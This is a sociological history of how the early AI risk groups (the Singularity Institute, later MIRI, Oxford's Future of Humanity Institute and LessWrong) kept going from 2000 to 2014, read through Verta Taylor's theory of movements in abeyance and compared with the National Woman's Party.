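# How the AI safety community persisted through years of little public attention

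## The early AI risk groups and research on movements that shrink but survive

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently escape human control. It is now an ordinary subject of political argument, but between about 2000 and 2014 it was the concern of a few dozen people, who worked from small offices in the United States and at Oxford University, and largely through mailing lists and blogs. The public did not know about them, and most AI researchers ignored them. Social scientists call the amount of attention an issue gets from the press, the public and politicians its public salience, and AI risk had very little. In this report, "the low-attention years" means the period from 2000 to 2014.

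In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on what might happen if machines became far more capable than people, and the subject reached newspapers and bestseller lists. By then the people worried about it already had two institutes, several donors, a large body of writing and a busy web forum. One would have expected most of them to drift away long before then, since they had careers, families and other causes to turn to, and the concern was unpopular and working on it brought little money or respect.

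Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied how movements survive between periods of wide support, mostly in the history of feminism. They call this holding period, when a movement continues at a low level of activity, abeyance. The history of the AI risk groups offers a way to test their specific ideas about what keeps a small group going.

### From the mailing lists to *Superintelligence*

The early groups grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond present limits. In the 1990s, a group of transhumanists who called themselves Extropians ran an email list where machine intelligence was a regular topic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American born in 1979, wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen. The title refers to the point at which machines smarter than humans begin to remake the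 world. Most of the later institutions trace back to Yudkowsky, Bostrom or people who argued with them online. The dates below for the Singularity Institute, the SL4 list and the two blogs come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | The Extropians' email list opens. |
| January 2000 | Yudkowsky posts "The Plan to Singularity" to three lists, the Extropians' among them. |
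| February 2000 | The first message goes out on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. |
| 2005 | Bostrom opens the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. |
| May 2006 | The Singularity Institute holds its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. |
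| November 2006 | The economist Robin Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky also writes. |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, a community blog, with those posts as its first material. |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |

The Singularity Institute began in 2000 as an effort to build AI rather than as a safety organization. Its founders stated its purpose on their tax forms as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and from 2001 to 2003 they backed a new programming language, Flare, for that work. During those years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, but the institute's official purpose changed more slowly. In 2007 it became the development of "safe, stable and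 self-modifying" AI and of a research community to work on it. In 2010 the institute added the general aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. Only in 2013, when it took a new name, did it add raising awareness and advising researchers to the purpose on its tax forms. Any claim that the institute kept a cause alive therefore needs to specify the cause, since its purpose in 2013 was some way from its founders' original one.

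Recruiting was more constant. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told readers of SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rational thinking. The book probably turned into the Sequences, a long series of essays that he finished in April 2009 and that became LessWrong's founding texts. The people who gathered around the two blogs to improve their reasoning became known as the rationalist community. By the end of 2009 the institute was calling LessWrong a key place for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

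By then, the subject was also getting some attention. In December 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook in the field. It was the first edition to mention Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI with safe goals, and it cited him. Nine years is a long wait for a textbook mention, but it means the later low-attention years were somewhat less isolated than the earlier ones.

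### How "abeyance" changed its meaning

The word "abeyance" came into sociology with nearly the opposite sense. Ephraim Mizruchi, an American sociologist, used it in *Regulating Society* (1983) for the ways in which a society holds on to people it has no place for. Mizruchi argued that every society sometimes has more people than positions, because birth rates rise, more people survive, or organizations cut posts and push out members. People on the margins are more likely to join protests, so to last, a society has to find something for them to do.

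Some of the remedies are deliberate, as when elites pass laws to bring potential dissidents back in. Others are unplanned, as when trade expands or a war or crusade takes up the spare men. Mizruchi's favorite cases were the medieval monasteries and the Beguinages, communities of lay religious women. People joined for their own reasons, not to control their rebellious tendencies, but joining settled them into regulated lives, and church and civic authorities noticed the benefit. Minstrels and other performers had more latitude than monks, and the authorities tolerated them as long as they did not challenge anyone important. In all these cases, abeyance helps maintain order by keeping restless people busy.

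Six years later Verta Taylor, also an American sociologist, took up the word for a different question. According to *Abeyance structure* (Johsua 2009), an entry in a French dictionary of social movements, Mizruchi had looked at how society neutralizes people who might protest, while Taylor wanted to know how protest survives when society has turned against it. She criticized scholars of 1960s movements for writing as if those movements had come from nowhere, an "immaculate conception" in her phrase. Taylor thought that the feminism of the 1960s had many ties to the campaign for women's votes of 1900 to 1920, and that most historians had missed them.

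In her account, as Johsua retells it, a movement builds a mass following and gains some influence, and then the political climate turns against it. Most supporters leave, and the most active members become politically and socially isolated. What they do next depends on whether ordinary life offers them a routine outlet for their skills and energy. If it offers too little, an alternative organization can provide a refuge. Activists with such a refuge are less likely to escalate a fight they cannot win and less likely to scatter, so they are still there and in touch with one another when conditions improve.

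An organization or network that plays this part is called an abeyance structure. Taylor assigned it three functions, which Kaftan (2020) quotes from the original article in *The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance*: it helps activist networks survive, preserves a stock of goals and tactics, and gives participants a collective identity with "a sense of mission and moral purpose". A group can perform one of these functions without the others. A mailing list, for example, can keep people in contact for years without preserving any tactics. The Singularity Institute kept much the same circle of people together while its goals changed, so it did better at maintaining networks than at preserving goals. A claim that a group "kept the movement going" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which functions the group performed.

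### Five traits of groups that last

Taylor also asked which features of an organization help it through such a period, and named five. Johsua gives the fullest definitions.

Temporality concerns how long members stay. A small group that remains loyal for years serves the organization better than a larger one whose heavy turnover would destabilize it. Experienced people remember the reasons for earlier decisions, and newcomers who leave after a year take their training with them.

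Purposive commitment is the strength of members' attachment to the group's beliefs, goals and tactics. In a downturn, activism becomes less rewarding and less likely to succeed, so a member who weighs the advantages of staying against the disadvantages has reason to leave for another organization. Members who are strongly attached to the cause are less likely to do so.

Taylor used "exclusiveness" to mean the narrowing of membership to a small, like-minded vanguard. The group has already lost its mass base, and a few similar people are enough to run it. They also avoid the constant negotiation that a broad coalition requires.

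In a centralized movement, a few people make the decisions. Centralization brings stability, coordination and technical expertise, which together let the movement maintain a minimum of activity even in its worst years.

Culture is the set of ideas members use to make sense of their position. They reject the established order, and most people around them think they are wrong or odd. An organization is more likely to keep its members if it can explain why they are in this position and why their work matters anyway.

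Several of these traits make growth harder. A closed vanguard under one leader can last a long time but have trouble admitting the people it needs in order to grow. *Organizing in abeyance* (White and Finnegan, 2016) quotes a related complaint by Traci Sawyers and David Meyer about American feminism in the 1980s, that continuity "comes at a price". Sawyers and Meyer thought the movement's radical and institutional wings had drifted apart while it was in abeyance, and that it had missed policy victories within its reach.

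Other sociologists have objected that Taylor focused on formal organizations at the expense of informal networks, or that she gave too much weight to conditions outside the group. Her method is also limited because she drew the traits from an organization that had survived. Without a comparable set of groups that failed, one cannot tell whether the traits caused the survival or whether many failed groups had them too.

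### The National Woman's Party

The organization was the National Woman's Party, which American suffragists founded in 1913 as the Congressional Union. It was the smaller, militant wing of the campaign for the vote. Taylor put its membership in the last years of that campaign at 60,000. A Library of Congress text, *Tactics and Techniques of the National Woman's Party Suffrage Campaign*, gives 50,000, compared with the two million members the mainstream suffrage association claimed. After women won the vote in 1920, the movement's organizations no longer had a common goal and split in two opposing directions.

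By Taylor's figures, the party had about 4,000 general members in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952. Whichever starting figure is right, it had lost at least 97 percent of its members by 1952. Only 627 members were active in 1947 and 200 in 1952, when they made up about one in seven of the general members.

After the Second World War, American culture celebrated the return to normal family life, and women's rights advocates had almost no access to political power. The 1947 bestseller *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex* described feminists as severe neurotics who were to blame for much of what was wrong with American society. According to Taylor, the party was by then the only group that still called itself "feminist".

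The five traits are easy to see in the party, and they were not always attractive. The members who remained had committed themselves for life and became isolated as a result. The party was also exclusive. Its leaders said they preferred a small elite to a broad membership, and one member described it as "an 'elect body' with a single point of agreement", which was the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed change to the US Constitution that would ban sex discrimination. Power was centralized in Alice Paul, the party's founder, whose style many members found autocratic. A letter that circulated in 1947 accused her of treating her own circle as an elite of "superabundant intellect and talents" and everyone else as common folk. The leadership also refused to let state branches recruit more widely, and the party lost members in disputes over this in 1947 and 1953.

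When the political climate changed in the early 1960s, members of the National Woman's Party played an important part in President Kennedy's creation of a Commission on the Status of Women in 1961. They also played an important part in adding the word "sex" to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed employment discrimination. In 1966 activists founded the National Organization for Women (NOW), which became the largest feminist organization in the country. Four of the ten people who signed its original statement of purpose belonged to the party. In the 1970s lobbyists for the Equal Rights Amendment met at Belmont House, the party's Washington headquarters, and visiting scholars stayed there.

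Four out of ten signers is a large share for a party with a couple of hundred active members in a country of nearly 200 million. It shows that the same people were present at the start and end of the quiet period, but not that NOW needed the party. The other six signers came from elsewhere, and the four might well have been feminists without Alice Paul. The Title VII episode is better evidence of the party's influence, because its members used an old tactic, attaching women's rights to a bill with another purpose, when it could succeed.

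The party was also less stable than "holding pattern" suggests. Between 1945 and 1952 it lost almost two-thirds of its general members. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, it would have had fewer than 200 members of any kind by the year activists founded NOW. An organization in abeyance can be dying out and still matter, if the movement revives soon enough.

### How far the idea stretches

Sociologists have since applied the theory well beyond American feminism. Taylor and Crossley (2022), in *Abeyance*, restate it in broader terms than Taylor used in 1989. They describe a movement in abeyance as one that sustains itself in a hostile environment and still mounts some challenge to those in power, though with different methods from those of a mass movement. Pockets of activity survive and can later become the starting points for a new cycle of "the same or a new movement". Under this version,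 a quite different cause may inherit the people and habits, whereas the 1989 account leads one to expect the old cause to return.

Johsua's second case, a French party of the far left, exposes an ambiguity in the original idea. The Ligue communiste révolutionnaire dates from 1966, grew rapidly during the uprising of May 1968 and benefited from the protests of the 1970s, but lost much of its membership in the 1980s. Like the National Woman's Party, it kept a small core of loyal members, held together by friendship and shared struggles, and its premises and printing press let it keep up some activity. But many of its members were putting their effort into trade unions and associations for the homeless and the unemployed during those years, because these seemed more useful than the party. When protest picked up again after the strikes of late 1995, members returned to it through both the party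 and these other groups. It is therefore unclear whether the abeyance structure was the party or the unions and associations that gave its members something to do. Johsua thinks the combination explains the party's survival. The same doubt arises wherever activists also belong to other institutions or communities, as some of the people who worried about AI did in universities and on general-purpose blogs.

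White and Finnegan studied a movement while it was still at a low point. They interviewed 36 people, most of them strategic leaders, in the American campaign for single-payer health care, under which the government would pay for everyone's treatment and private insurers would disappear. In 2010 President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, which extended coverage to tens of millions of people, but largely through private insurers. For single-payer activists, this was a defeat by their own allies. They disagreed about whether to attack a law that other progressives were celebrating and whether to move their campaign from Washington to the states.

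White and Finnegan conclude that the campaign had entered abeyance, which they distinguish from demobilization, the real end of a movement. A movement in abeyance keeps its collective energy and keeps rethinking its strategy. The distinction is sensible, but interviews with leaders are weak evidence of which state a movement is in, since leaders are the last people to leave. An outside observer in 2014 would have needed to know what had happened to the ordinary members.

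Repression is a harder test of abeyance theory than defeat. *Social movements in abeyance in non-democracies* (2015) uses published documents and 17 interviews to apply the theory to the women's movement in Franco's Spain, from the mid-1930s to 1975. It argues that some dictatorships push existing movements into abeyance and also shape where people organize, what they ask for and how they pursue it. The Taiwanese sociologist Lin (2024), in *未竟的革命與蟄伏的社會運動* ("The unfinished revolution and the dormant social movement"), starts from Taylor's article to discuss Hong Kong, where the authorities suppressed open protest after 2019 and people turned to indirect resistance in daily life.

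The concept of abeyance barely fits the Turkish case that Kaftan studied. The Turkish Women's Union helped win women the vote in 1934 and dissolved itself the next year. Kaftan describes the following 25 years as abeyance, but also reports that Turkey had no effective women's organizations in that time. Some former members stayed active in the ruling party's charities, and a few professional and philanthropic associations appeared. It is hard to tell from the evidence whether one movement survived or whether it ended and another began later, and the term abeyance explains nothing if it covers any quiet period between two active ones.

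*Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, an overview of the field from the ANU School of Politics & International Relations, sets out to develop criteria for deciding whether a movement is flourishing, in abeyance or over, which it treats as an open problem. Newspaper coverage, the obvious measure, can mislead badly. In 1976, members of the Women's Electoral Lobby in Australia were already complaining that the press thought their movement had ended because they had stopped marching with placards, when its influence on policy was only beginning. Likewise, the AI risk groups' low public profile is a poor guide to how active they were among themselves.

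The same overview compares abeyance with other accounts of what happens to movements. In Sidney Tarrow's life-cycle model, intense activism is naturally short-lived because the emotions behind it fade and the results dry up. A second account is that successful movements turn into things such as services, professions or government offices. A third is that movements decline because people come to see individual choice in the market, rather than collective action, as the natural way to get things done. Taylor's account puts the most weight on close friendships and shared values inside small organizations. The life-cycle model makes the clearest prediction about AI risk, but it looks wrong, because fourteen years is a long time for a burst of enthusiasm to last. However, Tarrow was writing about street protest, and people who write essays and run conferences may tire more slowly.

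### Applying the theory to AI risk

At least one person close to the subject has thought of comparing Taylor's feminists with people who worry about AI. This person contributes to the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The contributor looked for movements that pass through "winters" and then revive, and found Taylor's article. The post that followed consists mainly of quotations about the National Woman's Party, some of which struck the contributor as eerily familiar from effective altruism. The contributor calls the post a draft and admits to having no formal background in sociology. The contributor was also writing about effective altruism in general and the possibility of a future winter, and makes no claim about the small groups of 2000 to 2014.

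No scholarly study appears to have applied abeyance theory to the early AI risk groups. The theory comes from sociologists and the groups' history from participants and chroniclers, and the link between them is an inference that no one has tested with interviews or membership records of the kind Taylor had. At first sight, the theory fits in some ways. The groups were small, and their members stayed for a long time, had a strong sense of mission, and used a vocabulary that outsiders found strange. In other ways it fits badly. The National Woman's Party shrank from 60,000 members, while the Singularity Institute started with three founders and grew. Feminists in 1947 faced open hostility, while the AI risk groups mostly faced indifference, which is easier to bear but gives people less to rally against.

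There are four possible explanations for these groups' persistence, and more than one may be true. Small, closed institutes may have sustained the work by giving a few committed people salaries, colleagues and a reason to stay. A few wealthy donors may have kept it going, an explanation supported by a tradition that goes back to McCarthy and Zald (1977). Their *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* criticized sociologists for dwelling on grievances and beliefs and neglecting the practical problems of running a movement. Online forums and the friendships formed on them may have mattered more than any office or budget, since they cost little and could recruit strangers anywhere. Or the beliefs themselves may have been enough, because people convinced that humanity's survival is at stake have a reason to continue however few others agree. All four explanations face the objection that this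 was a new movement in its slow early years, with no earlier period of mass support to survive from.

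## The view that small, closed institutes kept the work going

Someone who wanted to work full time on AI risk in the early 2000s had almost nowhere to apply. Universities hired people to teach recognized subjects, and software companies hired them to build products. Some people wrote about AI risk in the evenings, but jobs and children tend to take time away from evening projects. The best argument for the institutes is that they paid a handful of researchers to work full time on an unpopular question, so those researchers already had years of practice when other people became interested.

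The argument is strongest for Yudkowsky. Tom Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes him as an autodidact who quit high school and worked outside academia. Without the Singularity Institute, he would probably have had to earn his living some other way. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford before FHI existed and could well have had an academic career without it, but with teaching duties and less freedom to choose his topics. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI for eighteen years, wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that he thought a group does its most useful work by writing about topics "before they become cool" and staying with them, and that this depends more on long-term funding with few conditions than on large sums.

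### The Singularity Institute before 2013

The Singularity Institute had little formal organization in its first few years. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses could not take donations until it had tax-exempt status in April 2001, and they had no executive director until Tyler Emerson took the job in March 2004. Emerson moved the institute from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. According to Timelines, the institute started the Singularity Summit and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor under his leadership. Both would have been harder from Georgia, since so many people with money and an interest in new technology lived in California.

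In 2007 Emerson's institute made the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, his open-source attempt to build general AI. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer with money from a Google program for student programmers. This complicates the view that the institute kept the concern about AI risk alive, because eight years after its founding it was still helping to pay for an attempt to build the kind of AI that worried Yudkowsky. After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down the next year.

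The institute's tax forms show the same gradual move away from building an AI. By 2013, building one was last on its list of official purposes, to be done only "as necessary". The institute reworded its purposes in 2010 and 2013, each time after a new leader arrived.

Michael Vassar became president in February 2009, and the institute nearly failed that year. In November an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that someone had been stealing from it. The loss was $118,803, about 19 percent of the institute's income that year, and Timelines attributes the theft to two former employees. The institute made Willey Labenz its chief compliance officer in December and its chief operating officer the following April. Small groups of friends often have weak financial controls, and this one survived largely because its donors stayed.

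The institute also started a visiting fellows program in 2009, which brought people to live and work alongside the staff for a few months. Jasen Murray was running it in February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an American group that evaluates charities for donors, interviewed him and others at the institute. Karnofsky's published notes give rough figures for the institute's spending. The fellows received room and board, and some of them another $1,500 a month, at a total cost of about $15,000 a month. Four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000 a year, with Yudkowsky paid the most. Salaries and fellows together took about $400,000 of a yearly budget of around $500,000, so the institute spent most of its money on keeping people housed and paid, which its defenders say is what institutes are for.

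Their work was less coherent. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as diet. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality, while Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals. The fellows were working on what it would mean for an AI to be friendly, and also on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of alien life. The staff thought that a real project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they had no immediate plans for more money.

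Karnofsky told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that they were the right team to do anything about it. They had few publications, mostly in philosophy, and no patents or products, and the people best placed to judge their arguments were mostly ignoring them. The staff replied that they had changed direction a lot, citing the abandoned programming language Flare as an example. They also worried that publishing general discoveries about AI could help somebody build a dangerous system first. Karnofsky thought they could publish or sell work in harmless areas such as translation, which would test whether they were as capable as they believed.

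By this evidence the institute was good at keeping people but poor at deciding what they should do. Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director in November, gave it clearer direction. Timelines credits him with making the institute more professional, improving its reputation with donors and shifting its focus to research. To make that shift, the institute had to decide what to do with its largest public activity.

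### The Singularity Summit

The Singularity Institute ran a public conference for seven years, which a closed group does not usually do. The first Singularity Summit was a one-day event at Stanford University in May 2006. Later ones were in San Francisco, San Jose and New York, and from 2009 each lasted a weekend. The speakers in 2006 included Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the idea of a singularity, and Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who had argued against remaking human beings with technology. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as the magician James Randi and Irene Pepperberg, who studied the intelligence of parrots. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker spoke in 2012. AI risk was one subject among many at the summits.

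In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had concentrated for twelve years on "movement-building" through the Summit, LessWrong and other programs. The aim was to develop a community of supporters and a pool of potential researchers. He was not using "movement" in the sociological sense.

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* web page puts the usual attendance at over 800 scientists, entrepreneurs, academics and others. A notice for a talk by the institute's staff at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, gives about 1,000. Both are the institute's own round numbers, not counts for a particular year, but even the lower figure is large for an organization with four full-time employees.

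The conference earned too little to support the rest of the institute. The staff told Karnofsky that it was "(slightly) revenue-positive". The institute benefited more from the people and press coverage it attracted. A front-page article in *TIME* covered the 2010 Summit, and the institute also listed coverage by NPR, *Scientific American*, *Forbes*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*. But reporters came to a conference about the singularity, and an article on Kurzweil's hopes for the future did little to make AI risk a public issue.

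Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had attended the Summit and become a supporter of the institute, told Karnofsky that the event was valuable, in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011). He ranked it below what he saw as the institute's main contribution, which was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. He said he had learned of the problem from the institute, and that AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of it.

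On December 6, 2012, the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organization in California. In its press release, Singularity University (2012) promised a bigger event organized around its own fields of study and said the Singularity Institute was becoming "more research-focused". 33rd Square's blog post *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) reported that the buyer also acquired the rights to the name "Singularity Institute", and described the purchase as part of an effort to merge the various Singularity brands. The institute therefore needed a new name, and became MIRI the next month.

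Some supporters were glad to see the Summit go. One of them, Joshua Fox, said it had always been "off-topic" for the institute. Singularity University did not continue the original tradition, and the closest thing to a successor was EA Global, the main conference of effective altruism. Willey Labenz, who had produced the last three Summits, organized EA Global in some years and brought her experience to it.

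The new work had begun before the sale. In November 2012, a month after the last Summit, the institute held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection (a system's reasoning about itself), and it held three more by the following September. The staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that one of their main questions was how to build a system that could repeatedly rewrite its own code while keeping the same overall goal, which is partly a problem in mathematical logic. The institute's rationality training had already moved to a separate organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, when Muehlhauser announced in April 2013 that the institute would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI, though 2013 was also the year it first listed raising awareness among its official purposes. It did continue one kind of outreach, conducting 75 interviews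 in 2013 and 2014, many of them with experts.

The Singularity Institute narrowed its work by choice, while its conference was drawing hundreds of people, because Muehlhauser thought it had done enough to build a community. This reverses the order Taylor described, in which a movement shrinks to a vanguard because it has lost its mass support. The institute was most closed at the end of the low-attention years, so being closed cannot explain how it survived the earlier ones.

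### How enhancement research sheltered other work at Oxford

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, a writer and information technology entrepreneur. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford University more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, for research on the problems of the coming century. Bostrom had heard about the plan from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to institute legend, Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner for donors, but Ough reports that Bostrom remembers no single turning point. A small part of the gift paid for FHI, initially for three years.

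That was enough for Bostrom and three salaried researchers. One of them, Sandberg, knew Bostrom from the Extropians' email list, and both men lodged for a time in the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's house. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding and examined the ethics of improving human abilities. The Oxford researchers took the part on cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or devices that might improve memory or concentration. Sandberg says openly that the plan was to produce the reports the funders expected while creating "a protected space" for the questions he and his colleagues cared about most.

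The arrangement worked because universities judge people by their scholarship. A grant on a respectable subject pays for researchers' time and leads to papers that help win the next grant. Meanwhile, the researchers have an office, a title and some spare hours for a subject that no funding panel would have approved. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. That record made it look less strange when FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008. Yudkowsky was among the speakers, and FHI published his chapters in the accompanying book.

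Bostrom and Sandberg were transhumanists who were interested in enhancement for its own sake, and Sandberg continued to work on it after FHI's focus had moved elsewhere, so it would be wrong to call the enhancement work a disguise. It is unclear how much of FHI's funding this work brought in. Sandberg attributes 60 percent of the funding from 2005 to 2016 to Martin's school at Oxford, 20 percent to the insurance company Amlin and 20 percent to private donors. That accounts for all of it without the European grant, perhaps because the grant money passed through another part of the university. Martin's gift kept the institute open, and the grant mainly gave it a respectable first project.

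Relying on academic grants made it harder for FHI to focus on its aims. Sandberg recalls having to do less relevant research "just to pay the bills", and he thinks that a fair amount of the institute's early output may have done more to satisfy its grants than to advance those aims. Hiring suffered too, because the appointment panels included outside faculty members who wanted candidates whose work they could follow. He quotes a LessWrong comment by someone at the institute, who complained that a lack of unrestricted money forced the staff to "chase academic funding pots". The writer also feared that private donors would look at the resulting papers, decide that FHI was not serious about its main subject, and keep their money, which would force the institute to chase more grants.

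FHI's members had discussed AI risk from the beginning, but for several years it was not a core part of their academic research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically on AI and circulated an early manuscript of the book there. It then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. During its first five years, then, the institute helped work on AI risk mostly by keeping Bostrom and a few like-minded people employed together until they turned to it.

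Bostrom also tried to protect his staff from ordinary academic life, with what Ough calls a "carapace" in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. In exchange they accepted temporary contracts and an ugly office building. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted to let them work "with the smallest possible number of distractions". The protection had large gaps in the early years, when Sandberg remembers feeling strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would recognize. The staff gained most of their freedom only after the low-attention years had ended, when donors began offering money with fewer conditions after 2014.

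### The two institutes and Taylor's five traits

Taylor's first trait, temporality, is about members who stay, and a few people at each institute did. Yudkowsky was at the Singularity Institute throughout, and Bostrom and Sandberg remained at FHI until Oxford closed it in 2024. Others came and went quickly. Emerson, Vassar, Willey Labenz and Michael Anissimov, who had joined as advocacy director in 2004, had all left the Singularity Institute by the end of January 2013, and its fellows stayed only for months. At FHI the turnover was deliberate. Sandberg explains that Oxford made it nearly impossible to fire anyone, so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 percent of them. He thinks this let it take chances on unusual people and selected for those who loved the work. Both institutes tolerated the kind of turnover that Taylor thought destabilizing,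 because the people who held the ideas stayed.

The National Woman's Party differed from both institutes in its purposive commitment. Its members held to one constitutional amendment for decades. The Singularity Institute dropped a programming language, a general AI project and a conference, and its founder reversed his view on whether it was good to build a superintelligence quickly. FHI described its mission in at least eight ways between 2005 and 2020, none of which mentioned AI. People at both institutes were committed to a very broad question, what advanced technology would do to humanity, and they changed their goals and tactics as their answers changed. That flexibility was useful, because a group as devoted to enhancement as Paul was to her amendment would not have dropped it around 2010 to work on AI.

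Both institutes were exclusive about staff, openly seeking a few exceptional people, but they were exclusive in little else. The Singularity Institute invited the public to its Summits, and FHI shared offices with a larger center for practical ethics and took part in a network of Oxford research groups. FHI could not even choose its own staff freely. The party's leaders, by contrast, refused to let their state branches recruit more widely.

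Yudkowsky and Bostrom were the dominant thinkers at their institutes, but each had much less control over his institute than Paul had over her party. Yudkowsky led the Singularity Institute's thinking while a series of other people managed it. In early 2011 its president was planning a panel on nutrition while its founder wrote about rationality, which is not the centralized coordination that Taylor had in mind. Bostrom did run FHI from beginning to end, but the university held the formal power over contracts and hiring, and Sandberg says that he and his colleagues gave structure, plans and hierarchy "minimal weight" and held hardly any planning meetings.

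Culture is the best fit. Sandberg remembers that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision". He and his colleagues believed that academics tend to work on what is already fashionable, so a small institute ought to study important subjects that nobody respected. This belief turned being ignored into a reason to continue. But Taylor was describing people who reject the established order, and FHI's researchers worked inside a very old part of it. Bostrom joked about this in a 2018 poem, writing that at Oxford "our spandex costumes / blend in with the scholarly gowns".

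So only one of the five traits fits both institutes well, and even that one needs a qualification. Both institutes survived anyway, which is some evidence that a group does not need all five. Secure salaries for two or three central people seem to have mattered more than any of the traits except culture.

### Whether closed bodies drive people away

Critics of such institutes can reply that a founder and a few loyal colleagues may keep an idea alive in a form that nobody else wants to join. The National Woman's Party is a good example. The 1947 letter accusing Paul of treating her circle as an elite repeated an old complaint. At the party's 1921 convention, Black women asked the leaders to take up the cause of those who still could not vote, and Paul turned them down. *Alice Paul Pulls the Strings* (Kirchway, 1921), an outraged report for *The Nation*, quotes a disheartened delegate as saying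 "This is the machine age" afterwards.

In 1921, just after American women won the vote and before the party's long isolation, its leaders were already controlling the agenda and turning away people with a strong claim on their help. Exclusiveness and centralization may therefore have been Paul's habits more than an adaptation to hard times, and they may have helped cause the isolation that they are supposed to have helped the party survive.

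FHI's relations with Oxford followed a similar pattern. Bostrom shielded his researchers from tedious work, but this also isolated them from the philosophers who would later decide the institute's future. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". In his 2021 letter of resignation from FHI, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues did not invest enough in university politics.

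The Singularity Institute had a different problem. It had no dues-paying members to overrule and no branches to restrain, and it looked for people through its fellowships and the Summit. But experts were not persuaded, and its reluctance to publish general discoveries gave them less to be persuaded by. It was fairly open to criticism, however. Murray and Willey Labenz corrected and commented on Karnofsky's unflattering notes before he made them public. Readers of LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had started, discussed the institute's finances. One of them set out to examine its funding in *SIAI* (2011), after declaring that they had no affiliation with it and had never given it money. LessWrong also carried Karnofsky's longer critique in 2012, whereas Paul's opponents had to circulate a letter.

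Criticism may have helped the institute. Within about two years of the 2011 interview, Vassar had left to found a medical advice company, the Summit was gone, and the staff were running workshops on a defined set of problems. The dates don't show how much of this was due to Karnofsky and how much to Muehlhauser's own judgment, but an institute closed to criticism would probably not have moved so far in the direction its critics wanted.

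Working in a closed way did make it harder for the Singularity Institute to recruit established AI researchers, and there FHI had the advantage. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference in Oxford on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, gave the keynote. Few institutes of FHI's size could have attracted him with a program that also included the philosopher Daniel Dennett. FHI's researchers complained about the university's panels and paperwork, but belonging to a famous university helped FHI attract such speakers.

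## The view that a few donors kept it going

The salaries, the fellows' rent and the conferences all needed funding. At Oxford, the money came mainly from James Martin, whose gift opened FHI. The Singularity Institute had no university supporting it and no founding gift on that scale, so its accounts are better evidence of what donors did and didn't make possible.

### Why discontent is not enough

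Until the 1970s, most sociologists thought social movements formed because people were badly off or angry. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald replied that almost any society has enough discontent to supply a movement, so discontent cannot explain why only some movements last. They looked instead at money, staff and organization, an approach that became known as resource mobilization theory.

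McCarthy and Zald also divided a movement's supporters by what each stood to gain. Beneficiaries would be directly better off if the movement won, as tenants would be under rent control. Those they called conscience adherents agree with the goal but would gain nothing themselves. If some conscience adherents are rich, a movement organization can survive even when its beneficiaries are poor or uninterested.

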